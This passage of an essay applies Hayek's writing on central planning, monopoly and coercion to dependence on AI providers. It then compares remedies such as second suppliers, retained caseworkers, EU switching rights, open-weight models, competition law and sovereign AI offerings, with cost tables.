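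Even without central direction, relying on the same model could weaken the market process that Hayek described. Suppose a hundred bakers each estimate next month's demand for bread, and each is typically wrong by 10 percent. If their mistakes are independent, some bake too much and others too little, and their average estimate is typically wrong by only about 1 percent. If they all follow the same model and it is wrong by 10 percent, the town has 10 percent too much or too little bread. The bakers would still own their shops and set their own prices, but those prices would reflect one estimate instead of a hundred.

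## Would Hayek's warning about economic control apply to private AI providers?

Hayek also had a political objection to central planning, and it would stand even if AI gave planners all the knowledge they needed. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) argued that a government that directs the whole economy ends up deciding how people live, even if nobody wanted it to. He was writing about states, with Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union in mind, so it isn't obvious that his argument covers companies.

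### Control of the means

Planners of Hayek's time often promised to direct only economic matters and leave the rest of life free. Hayek replied that people want money and goods mostly as a means to other ends, such as travelling, bringing up children or publishing their opinions. Whoever has sole control of the means, he wrote, "must also determine which ends are to be served." For example, a government that controls the paper supply can silence a newspaper without censoring it, and one that controls foreign currency can keep people from buying foreign books without banning any.

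The argument depends on the word "sole". If one paper merchant refuses to supply a newspaper, the newspaper can buy from another. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek called private property the most important guarantee of freedom, even for people who own none, because it divides control among many owners who act independently. For example, a member of a small religious minority can find work as long as some fellow believers own businesses.

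Hayek thought that replacing many owners with one creates power that nobody had before. If one of a hundred employers dislikes a worker, she can apply to the other ninety-nine. But if a single body takes over all hundred firms, its dislike can end her career.

### How a democracy could get there

Hayek expected voters in a democracy to agree to have an economic plan without agreeing on its purpose, like people who commit to a journey together before choosing a destination. He did not think they would choose tyranny.

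In a legislature with three equal parties, all three could favour planning and still vote down every plan. One party might want a plan that puts housing first, another factories, and the third hospitals. If each prefers its own plan to no plan, but would rather have no plan than either of the others, every plan loses by two votes to one.

The public then loses patience, and the legislature hands the choice to experts. When the plans of separate agencies conflict, people call for one authority to combine them. The legislature can still criticise the combined plan, but can only accept or reject it as a whole. Each step has a practical reason. Hayek also thought controls in one market would require controls in others, until planning covered nearly everything.

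Hayek accepted that a legislature that has agreed on an aim can safely leave the details to officials, but he thought it gives up control if it lets them choose between aims. In the benefits office, raising the model's cut-off from 50 to 70 is a choice between aims, even though it looks like a detail, because it puts saving money ahead of paying people who may have had good reasons for reporting late. Hayek never discussed such a case, but his distinction suggests that legislators should make that choice themselves.

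### Did free welfare states prove him wrong?

Hayek claimed that once a government controls a large enough share of the economy, it indirectly controls almost everything. His example was Germany in 1928, where public authorities controlled 53 percent of national income. But government spending in France, Denmark and Sweden has exceeded half of national output for much of the past forty years, and all three are still free countries.

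Hayek's defenders reply that he was warning against central direction of production, not welfare spending. The Road to Serfdom supports them. It says that a rich society could guarantee everybody enough food, shelter and clothing without endangering freedom, and it favours state help in organising insurance against sickness and accidents. Government spending as a share of national income also overstates how much the government controls. If a government collects half of national income and pays out three-fifths of that as pensions, pensioners decide how to spend 30 percent of national income and the government directly decides the use of only 20 percent.

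Scholars disagree about how far this defence goes. Bruce Caldwell, who edited the book, reads it as an attack on full command planning. Andrew Farrant and Edward McPhail reply that Hayek later applied its arguments to the welfare state, so welfare states that have stayed free count against his argument.

I think the claim about sole control of the means survives this objection, but the claim that planning keeps spreading does not. Britain nationalised coal, railways and steel after 1945. Voters removed the government in 1951, and later governments sold all three industries. Britain's experience bore out some early critics, who had told Hayek that the real safeguard against dictatorship was a government fully responsible to the people.

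That safeguard works only if a new government can change course, which would be hard if its offices had lost the staff they needed to work without AI.

### Does the warning cover companies?

Hayek worried about private monopolies. He wrote that a customer who faces a monopolist is "at his mercy", and he counted the businessmen who organised monopolies among the main sources of the drift towards totalitarianism. But he expected these businessmen to lose control in the end, because a state that lets such power grow "cannot afford to let this power rest entirely in private control."

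In 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's models and threatened to compel the company to supply the Pentagon. These actions are weak evidence for Hayek's theory, even though they resemble what he predicted. Governments control exports of dangerous technologies even when many companies make them, so officials might have done the same in a market with fifty AI providers.

Some economists have drawn political conclusions about AI from Hayek's work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power. Acemoglu, writing in Diplomatic Courier, grants that Google's or Microsoft's control of information is not like the Chinese Communist Party's, but argues that even centralisation that seems benign has political costs, because companies that profit from constant online engagement encourage outrage and extremism.

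These are general warnings about concentration. The claim that a provider could decide which ends its customers may pursue is a further inference, which neither Hayek nor these economists make in these passages. No provider has sole control today, so a newspaper that one company refuses to serve can rent another model or run an open-weight one. Switching would not help if every good model came with the same restriction, whether the companies had agreed on it or a government had imposed it.

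### The only spring in the oasis

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek defined coercion as threatening someone with harm so that their least bad choice is the one the coercer wants. Charging a high price is not normally coercion. A famous painter can charge whatever he likes, because nobody has to have a portrait. But if people settle at an oasis expecting to buy water at a reasonable price, and then all the springs but one dry up, the owner of the last spring can make them do whatever he wants. Hayek called this a clear case of coercion.

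Other defenders of free markets disagreed. An essay from the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, argues that Hayek's view is an error because the owner is only refusing to make an exchange. Hamowy, in *Hamowy's Critique of Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, objected that the definition counts too many things as coercion. If a host invites a guest on condition that he washes the dishes, they seem to have made a free bargain. But by Hayek's definition, the host might be coercing the guest if the guest cares desperately about his social position.

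In a reply reprinted in *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique* (1981), Hayek argued that an offer which only adds to a person's choices is never coercion, however high the price. The case is different, he argued, if people had a right to count on a service and the owner now offers it only on unusual terms, because that leaves them worse off than before. He thought that in such cases, and when only one doctor is available for an urgent operation, the owner or doctor should have to help and charge no more than a normal price. He admitted that the exact line "may be difficult to state".

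His examples suggest four conditions for coercion by a seller. Hayek did not write about AI, so the last two columns below are inferences.

| Condition | The oasis | Most AI customers now | An office without a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service is indispensable | People die without water | No, though losing it would be costly for some | Yes, because claimants would miss their rent |
| There is no alternative | The other springs are dry | No, as several companies sell good models | Yes, until the office connects another model or trains new staff |
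| People could reasonably count on it | They settled there expecting a fair price | Sometimes | Arguably, if the provider encouraged the office to rely on it |
| The owner uses it to make them serve his purposes | They must do whatever he demands | Rarely, as far as anyone knows | Depends on what the provider demands |

On this reading, a hard bargain can become coercion even if the demand stays the same. Suppose a provider will serve the benefits office only if it stops publishing error rates. That is a hard bargain while the office still has clerks to do the work, but it is coercion once they have gone.

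An important difference is that the office removed its own alternative by letting its clerks go, whereas the settlers did not dry up the other springs. A provider could fairly say that it never promised to keep the same terms for ever. But the claimants had no part in the decision to let the clerks go.

Anthropic did not coerce its customers when it switched off two groups of models in June 2026, because it demanded nothing from them and its other models kept working. The slowdown of Ukraine's Starshield service that October is closer to Hayek's oasis example, because soldiers' lives depended on the connection and no substitute was ready. The slowdown was coercion in Hayek's sense if somebody caused it to make Ukraine change its behaviour, but nobody has established that.

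### Hayek, Eucken and Böhm on private power

Hayek thought private monopoly was "scarcely ever complete and even more rarely of long duration", while a government can protect its own monopoly from competitors and critics. Even if railways, road transport and electricity all had to be monopolies, he preferred to leave them in separate private hands. He accepted strict price controls on such companies, even if service became somewhat worse as a result. *When Liberty Presupposes Order* quotes a 1933 letter in which he told Mises that the new liberalism was not laissez-faire, the view that governments should leave markets alone.

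Competition among AI models so far fits Hayek's optimism that monopolies are temporary, since newcomers overtook Google within a few years. But even a temporary monopoly can outlast many elected governments. ASML still has no rival in the most advanced lithography, and the Southern Pacific railroad dominated Californian politics for about three decades.

The economist Walter Eucken and the lawyer Franz Böhm, who worked together in Freiburg from the 1930s, were less willing to wait. They founded ordoliberalism, a German school of thought whose followers want the state to set and enforce the rules of competition without directing production. According to ProMarket, they thought private power endangered citizens as well as consumers and workers, because it constantly tends to take over political power.

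Bazantova (2019) writes that Böhm considered economic coercion similar in principle to state coercion, and calls this the main difference between ordoliberalism and classical liberalism. Ordoliberals feared that a powerful company could keep its position without having the best product, by deterring customers from accepting better offers.

In a hypothetical contract, an insurer's AI work costs $10 million a year at list price, but the provider gives a 20 percent discount if the insurer buys from nobody else, so the insurer pays $8 million. If it gave a tenth of the work to a new rival, it would lose the discount and owe its old provider $9 million for the rest. The rival couldn't win that work even by doing it for free. Hayek's potential competition would be of little use here unless the rival could take over most of the work at once.

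Ordoliberals also worried about how contracts affect people outside them. An ordoliberal text quoted in Ordnungspolitisches Portal's *Fathers of regulatory policy* points out that agreements to restrict competition usually benefit the companies involved but reduce the freedom of a great many others. Claimants would be in a similar position if a benefits office and its AI provider agreed to keep error rates secret.

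Wörsdörfer writes that the ordoliberals were concerned with private power, while Hayek was more interested in knowledge. That seems right about Hayek's 1945 essay but less so about *The Road to Serfdom*, which is mainly about power. Hayek and the ordoliberals disagreed mostly about how far competition would limit private power without help from the law.

Avenir Suisse, a Swiss think tank that favours free markets, agrees with Eucken that business and politics should stay separate. But it thinks competition law is the wrong tool in Elon Musk's case, because Tesla has many competitors and SpaceX created a new market. It recommends constitutional checks and openness about lobbying and campaign money instead. Those measures address AI companies' election spending, which competition law would not stop. But Musk had influence over Ukraine's army largely because no other satellite network was as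 good as his, so monopoly power was at least part of the problem.

### If the state took control

Hayek's argument also counts against putting all AI under state control. If one of five independent providers refuses to serve a lawyer, she can try the other four. If the government owned the only provider, it could stop her from using AI to prepare a case against the government.

Supporters of public ownership can reply that voters at least have some control over a government. Hayek thought a state monopoly would weaken this control. A minister who exposed mistakes in a state-owned model would be admitting that her own government had failed, and the officials responsible for correcting abuses would have an interest in hiding them.

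A government can have this power without owning the companies. If it could direct every provider as the US government directed Anthropic in June 2026, customers would gain little from having several to choose from.

The objection is to exclusive control, so it does not rule out regulation or a public model that competes with private ones. In his reply to Hamowy, Hayek argued that governments should use force only under general rules that people know beforehand and apply equally to everyone. The June order did not meet this standard, because it singled out one company's models and did not describe the danger. A published rule for every model with a certain level of hacking ability would come much closer to meeting it.

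Officials can't always write rules for a new AI model before they know what it can do. Hayek allowed exceptions to the normal limits on government during wars and other temporary disasters. If new models keep bringing new dangers every few months, a government may always have an emergency to cite as a reason for exceeding those limits.

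## What could reduce the dependence, and at what cost?

Most proposals for reducing dependence on AI providers either give buyers alternatives or limit what a provider can do to buyers who have none. Few involve the exclusive state control that Hayek feared. The costs of these proposals differ greatly, and several replace one dependence with another.

### A second supplier and some trained staff

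An agency can pay a second provider and regularly send it real work. This protects the agency if its first provider raises prices, retires a model or ends the contract. It doesn't help if both providers stop working at once, either because they rent from the same cloud company or because one government stops them both. To prepare for that, the agency needs to keep people who can decide cases by hand.

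Suppose an agency has automated work that would take 1,000 caseworkers. A second supplier costs $3 million a year, including regular tests. Keeping 150 caseworkers, enough to do 15 percent of the work by hand, costs $9 million a year, at $60,000 each. A month without service would do $200 million of damage, including harm to claimants.

The two protections together cost $12 million a year, which is 6 percent of $200 million. Because they protect against different events, the agency cannot decide which to buy just by checking whether the yearly chance of losing service for a month is above 6 percent. If one provider stops, the second takes over after three days and prevents 90 percent of the damage. If every provider stops, only the caseworkers help, and they prevent 40 percent of the damage by taking the most urgent cases first.

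| Yearly chance of a month-long cut-off | Expected loss with no fallback | Saved by a second supplier if one provider stops (cost $3 million) | Saved by caseworkers if all providers stop (cost $9 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 million | $1.8 million | $0.8 million |
| 2% | $4 million | $3.6 million | $1.6 million |
| 5% | $10 million | $9 million | $4 million |
| 10% | $20 million | $18 million | $8 million |
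| 15% | $30 million | $27 million | $12 million |

The second supplier is worth its cost if the first is likely to fail for a month at least once in 60 years. The caseworkers are worth their cost only if all providers are likely to stop at least once in about nine years, which seems much less plausible.

Keeping the caseworkers costs only $3 million extra if they spend two-thirds of their time on difficult cases and on checking the model's decisions, which the agency would have to pay someone to do anyway. That is worth paying if the yearly chance of a total cut-off is above 3.75 percent. The caseworkers can also train new staff if the stoppage lasts, while an agency with none left would have nobody to do the training. At the pace assumed in the earlier caseworker example, 150 people can rebuild a staff of 1,000 in eighteen months.

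All these probabilities are guesses. The June 2026 suspension does little to help estimate them, because Anthropic's older models kept working. But an agency can test its fallback by switching off its main model for a day every few months.

### A legal right to leave

Laws can make it cheaper to switch providers. The European Union's Data Act, most of which took effect on 12 September 2025, lets cloud customers switch providers or use several at once, according to the European Commission. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that after a customer asks to leave, the old provider has up to two months to prepare and normally 30 days to complete the move, and must keep the service available throughout. The provider can charge only for costs directly linked to the move until 12 January 2027, and nothing from that date, according to the regulator's *Switching charge*.

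The law firm Heuking (2026) considers 30 days realistic for switching simple cloud services but not complex ones. In exceptional cases, switching can take up to seven months, according to Deloitte Legal's *Cloud switching under the EU Data Act*. The Pentagon took about that long to remove Claude.

Under the EU Data Act, cloud providers can still charge a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. They can also charge for moving data between two clouds that a customer uses in parallel, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (2025). These transfer charges could make it more expensive to keep a second supplier ready, although Techzine's *EU Data Act in force as of today* (2025) reports that large cloud companies were already dropping them when the law took effect.

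Banning switching fees often removes only a small part of the cost of leaving a provider. The office described earlier could save $500,000 a year with a rival but would pay $3 million to move. If $100,000 of that is a switching fee, the ban would reduce the cost to $2.9 million, still more than the $2.5 million the office would save in five years. The remaining cost is for rebuilding connections, testing the new model and retraining staff.

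The EU may also weaken the law. A draft described in National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* would exempt some contracts signed by 12 September 2025 from most switching duties until the contracts expire, though not from the ban on fees. The exemption would cover services that a provider has largely adapted to one customer, which are probably among the hardest to leave. Member governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the change is not yet law.

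Switching rights create no obvious new dependence, but they help more with a planned change of provider than with an emergency. A provider under a foreign order to stop service immediately may be unable to obey both that order and the Data Act.

### Running an open-weight model

An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or receives a government order. It can also test the model whenever it likes and decide when to replace it.

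Running a model on its own machines is expensive for a small agency. Suppose the machines cost $400,000 and last four years, and the agency needs two engineers at $150,000 a year each. It would pay $400,000 a year, compared with $18,000 for a hosted model at $1,500 a month. If 40 such agencies shared the machines and engineers, each would pay $10,000 a year.

The agency would also have to accept a model perhaps six months behind the best. Vincent, Prewitt and Li doubt that open models alone would spread power widely, because the best closed models may stay ahead and people need capital to profit from open ones (*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, 2025).

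Publishing a model also helps people who would misuse it. Nobody can cut off a hospital that has its own copy, and the same is true of a criminal gang. Anthropic could add a new classifier to Fable 5 within weeks, whereas the developer of a published model can't recall the copies, and skilled users can often remove its safeguards. This is a good reason not to publish the most dangerous models, but a weaker reason to withhold models whose abilities are already widely available.

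A provider can also install a closed model on machines that the customer controls, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon. The customer can then keep using the model during a dispute, and the provider doesn't have to publish the model. But few customers have enough bargaining power to get such terms.

In either case the buyer still needs chips and, eventually, a newer model. Abdillahi warns in her Atlantic Council essay that a Chinese model may come with content controls that serve the Chinese state's interests.

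### Competition law and a duty to serve

Competition authorities can block mergers and forbid contracts that punish customers for trying a rival. This could keep more model and cloud companies in business. But Akimitsu argues that competition law can't reach the most concentrated parts of the supply chain, because they are under foreign or state control. Governments have to use export controls or subsidies for domestic production instead.

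A utility-style rule would require a provider to serve every lawful customer on equal terms. It might have protected the coding tool Windsurf when Anthropic sharply reduced its access to Claude. But the rule would need exceptions, since a provider has good reason to refuse a customer that uses the provider's model outputs to train a competing model. In a dispute like the one over Cursor, a regulator would have to decide whether this was the provider's real reason. The regulator would also need enough information and power to enforce its decision, as California's railroad regulators found.

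A duty to serve could also discourage investment, because a company that has to rent its best model to rivals at a regulated price may spend less on developing the next one. Vincent and colleagues cite a 2004 opinion in which the US Supreme Court made this argument about telephone networks.

Competition law and a duty to serve restrain companies, but neither stops a foreign government from ordering a company to withdraw. Both measures also make buyers more reliant on the regulator, which companies may try to influence.

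### Public models and public experts

Goodwin and Salem want career civil servants to design and build the AI tools that government needs, especially for national security, rather than have it depend on private companies' models. If that required training new frontier models, the cost per official could be enormous.

Expertise costs much less. Fifty specialists paid $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year. They could adapt open-weight models, test vendors' products and maintain the agency's own software. Goodwin and Salem add that civil servants could warn legislators about new uses of AI before they become routine. But experts help only if officials listen to them. The Pentagon had run its own tests of Claude but did not use the results in its memo on supposed backdoors.

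Marciniak wants universities to have enough computing power to check companies' claims without relying on those companies. Free cloud credits can help researchers, but may also steer them towards topics that suit the donor's platform. Publicly owned computers avoid this problem, though they probably still use Nvidia's chips.

Public models could give citizens another choice, but Hayek's objection would apply if the state allowed no others.

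### What "sovereign AI" buys

Many governments are buying products that promise more control. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), examines what five large American companies and a selection of smaller ones sell as sovereign AI. It relies on public information, so it is a better guide to what the companies offer than to how their products perform in a crisis.

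By June 2026 Nvidia had led or helped build "AI factories" in 25 countries. These are ready-made data centres, often run by a national telephone company. Data can stay in the country, and local developers may get access to advanced processors for the first time. But the chips are Nvidia's, and moving to another chipmaker could require extensive software rewrites. The buyer also depends on US export policy. For example, US controls on Nvidia's chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

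Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer several kinds of sovereign cloud:

| Arrangement | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The American company runs the cloud with extra controls | Data stay in a chosen region, and some customers hold the encryption keys | The company must still obey US law |
| A local company runs the cloud | Local staff control access, under local law | The technology comes from an American company |
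| The cloud is cut off from the provider's global network | Service may continue through an outside disruption | The customer still relies on American technology |

In France, for example, the defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs a cloud built on Google's technology. Amazon owns its European cloud through German subsidiaries, but only staff living in the EU operate it, so it falls between the first two arrangements.

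Meinhardt and colleagues also found 18 national partnerships with OpenAI. About half involve Stargate, its data-centre programme, and six deal only with education. Partner countries can adapt OpenAI's models to local languages and needs, but can't inspect or change the underlying systems. OpenAI can also reverse its plans, as it did when it shelved its British Stargate project.

According to the study, many of these products "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". They move the machines or change which law applies, but leave the underlying suppliers in place. Smaller companies have the same problem. Sovereign Australia AI, for instance, relies on Nvidia's chips.

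The study recommends open-weight models as one way to reduce dependence on a model company, but accepts that buyers will still need American suppliers. HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the study's authors advises Google. The main finding is unfavorable to these companies, but the advice to accept some dependence on them is in their interest.

South Korea has gone further than most countries to reduce its dependence. Its government chose five teams to build models and gave them funding, computing power and data-centre support. Brause and Mulani's *Visions of Sovereign AI* rates the country as partially sovereign, and only the United States and China as fully sovereign. South Korea also produces much of the memory used in AI chips, which gives it some bargaining power.

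Meinhardt and colleagues don't say what the Korean programme cost. Japan's rare-earth programme gives a better idea of the price of partial independence, though not in AI. The government offered companies about $513 million, and the full cost also includes whatever the companies spent themselves. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell by about a third before progress stalled.

Brookings (2026) concludes that almost no country can control every layer of AI supply. It recommends that governments map their dependence at each layer, fix what they can and spread the remaining dependence among several partners. Poorer countries can also negotiate as a group. Abdillahi proposes joint African negotiations and suggests using the framework of the continent's free trade area, though agreeing on a common position would take time.

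### Rules for government contracts

Governments can regain some control through contract terms. A disclosure rule could require vendors to name every model inside a product and report changes to it. In early 2026, such a list would have helped American agencies trying to find Claude inside other companies' products, though it would not have identified every piece of finished code written with Claude. Governments could also require agencies to publish settings that affect people's rights, such as the benefits office's cut-off of 50 or 70.

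Legislators could also decide which uses of AI need their approval. Goodwin and Salem suggest that Congress ban contractors from supplying AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, or make the Pentagon certify that it doesn't use AI for these purposes. They point to Section 889 of a 2019 defence law, which restricted government purchases involving certain Chinese companies and left agencies to write the detailed rules. Agencies take public comment on such rules, so citizens would have more say than they did in the emails between Anthropic and the Pentagon. But Congress works slowly, and a list of banned uses will miss some that nobody foresaw.

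A contract can require a provider to give notice before it withdraws, and the notice period should match the time the buyer needs to replace the model. OpenAI initially gave Cursor about eleven weeks, which would be too short for an agency that needs seven months. No contract can guarantee notice if a government orders an immediate stop. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to go to court to challenge any order to suspend their European services, but customers could lose service while the case continued.

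These rules add paperwork and may discourage small vendors, who can least afford lawyers. According to Marciniak, private power most threatens people's rights when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. This suggests applying the rules where all four conditions hold, as they could for a benefits system but would not for a museum's translation tool.

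### Sharing the income

None of these remedies restores the wages or bargaining power that people lose if AI replaces their work. Davidson's proposal to give every citizen investments would spread the income from AI. Vincent and colleagues would instead give more power to the people who produce the information that AI companies use.

Information is expensive to create and cheap to copy, so competition tends to push its price towards zero. A journalist who refuses to license her articles has little effect on an AI company that can use thousands of other articles. Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers and other producers bargain together over payment and permitted uses, through organisations they trust. They want competition authorities to make clear that such bargaining is legal, since agreements among sellers can break competition law.

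The payments might be small. If AI companies paid $10 billion a year to 100 million contributors, each would receive $100. Control over how their contributions are used could matter more to contributors than the money. For example, an association of insurers could let a provider use its members' corrections to improve the service those members receive, but not to sell roof assessments to others.

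The proposal to have an organisation bargain for people who contribute data is mostly untested, and it works only if companies can't get equivalent data elsewhere. Higher prices for data could also hurt small AI developers more than large ones. Contributors would come to depend on the organisation, so they would need a way to leave it or replace its leaders.

### The case against acting

Caution also has drawbacks. In the earlier example of Denmark, a rule that delayed the use of AI by one year would mean forgoing working time worth €2 billion. Abdillahi warns that requiring companies to host AI locally could slow the arrival of useful tools for health, farming and finance. An office that chooses a weaker model to avoid a foreign supplier may make more mistakes every day, even if that supplier would never have cut it off.

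Governments can also use sovereignty as an excuse for protectionism. A domestic AI company benefits if officials describe its foreign rivals as a security risk, and buyers may then have fewer alternatives and have to accept a worse product. Brookings also warns of incompatible national standards and public investments that duplicate one another or go to waste.

These objections are strong against replacing all foreign suppliers, but much weaker against listing the models an office uses, testing a second supplier or keeping a few experts. Those measures cost relatively little and can help the office find out whether it needs anything more expensive.

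| Remedy | Few suppliers | Hard to go back | Leverage | Control of public decisions | People's lost income | New or remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested second supplier | No | Helps change provider, not work without AI | Reduces one company's | No | No | Shared clouds, chips and governments |
| Trained staff | No | Yes | Yes | Helps if staff check the model | Slightly | Continued funding for staff |
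| Open-weight model on own machines | Partly | Helps with leaving a provider | Yes, until machines or models need replacing | Allows closer inspection | No | Chips and future models |
| Right to switch | Partly | Lowers some costs | Partly | No | No | None obvious |
| Competition law and duty to serve | Yes, for models and clouds | No | Reduces companies', not foreign governments' | No | No | Regulators |
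| Public experts and computing | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, if officials use the expertise | No | Chips and the state |
| Sovereign AI from American suppliers | No | No | Sometimes reduces it | Partly | No | The same suppliers |
| Contract rules | No | Notice gives time to prepare | Partly | Yes | No | Officials who enforce the rules |
| Shared ownership or bargaining | No | No | Partly | No | Yes, if payments are large | The state or bargaining organisations |
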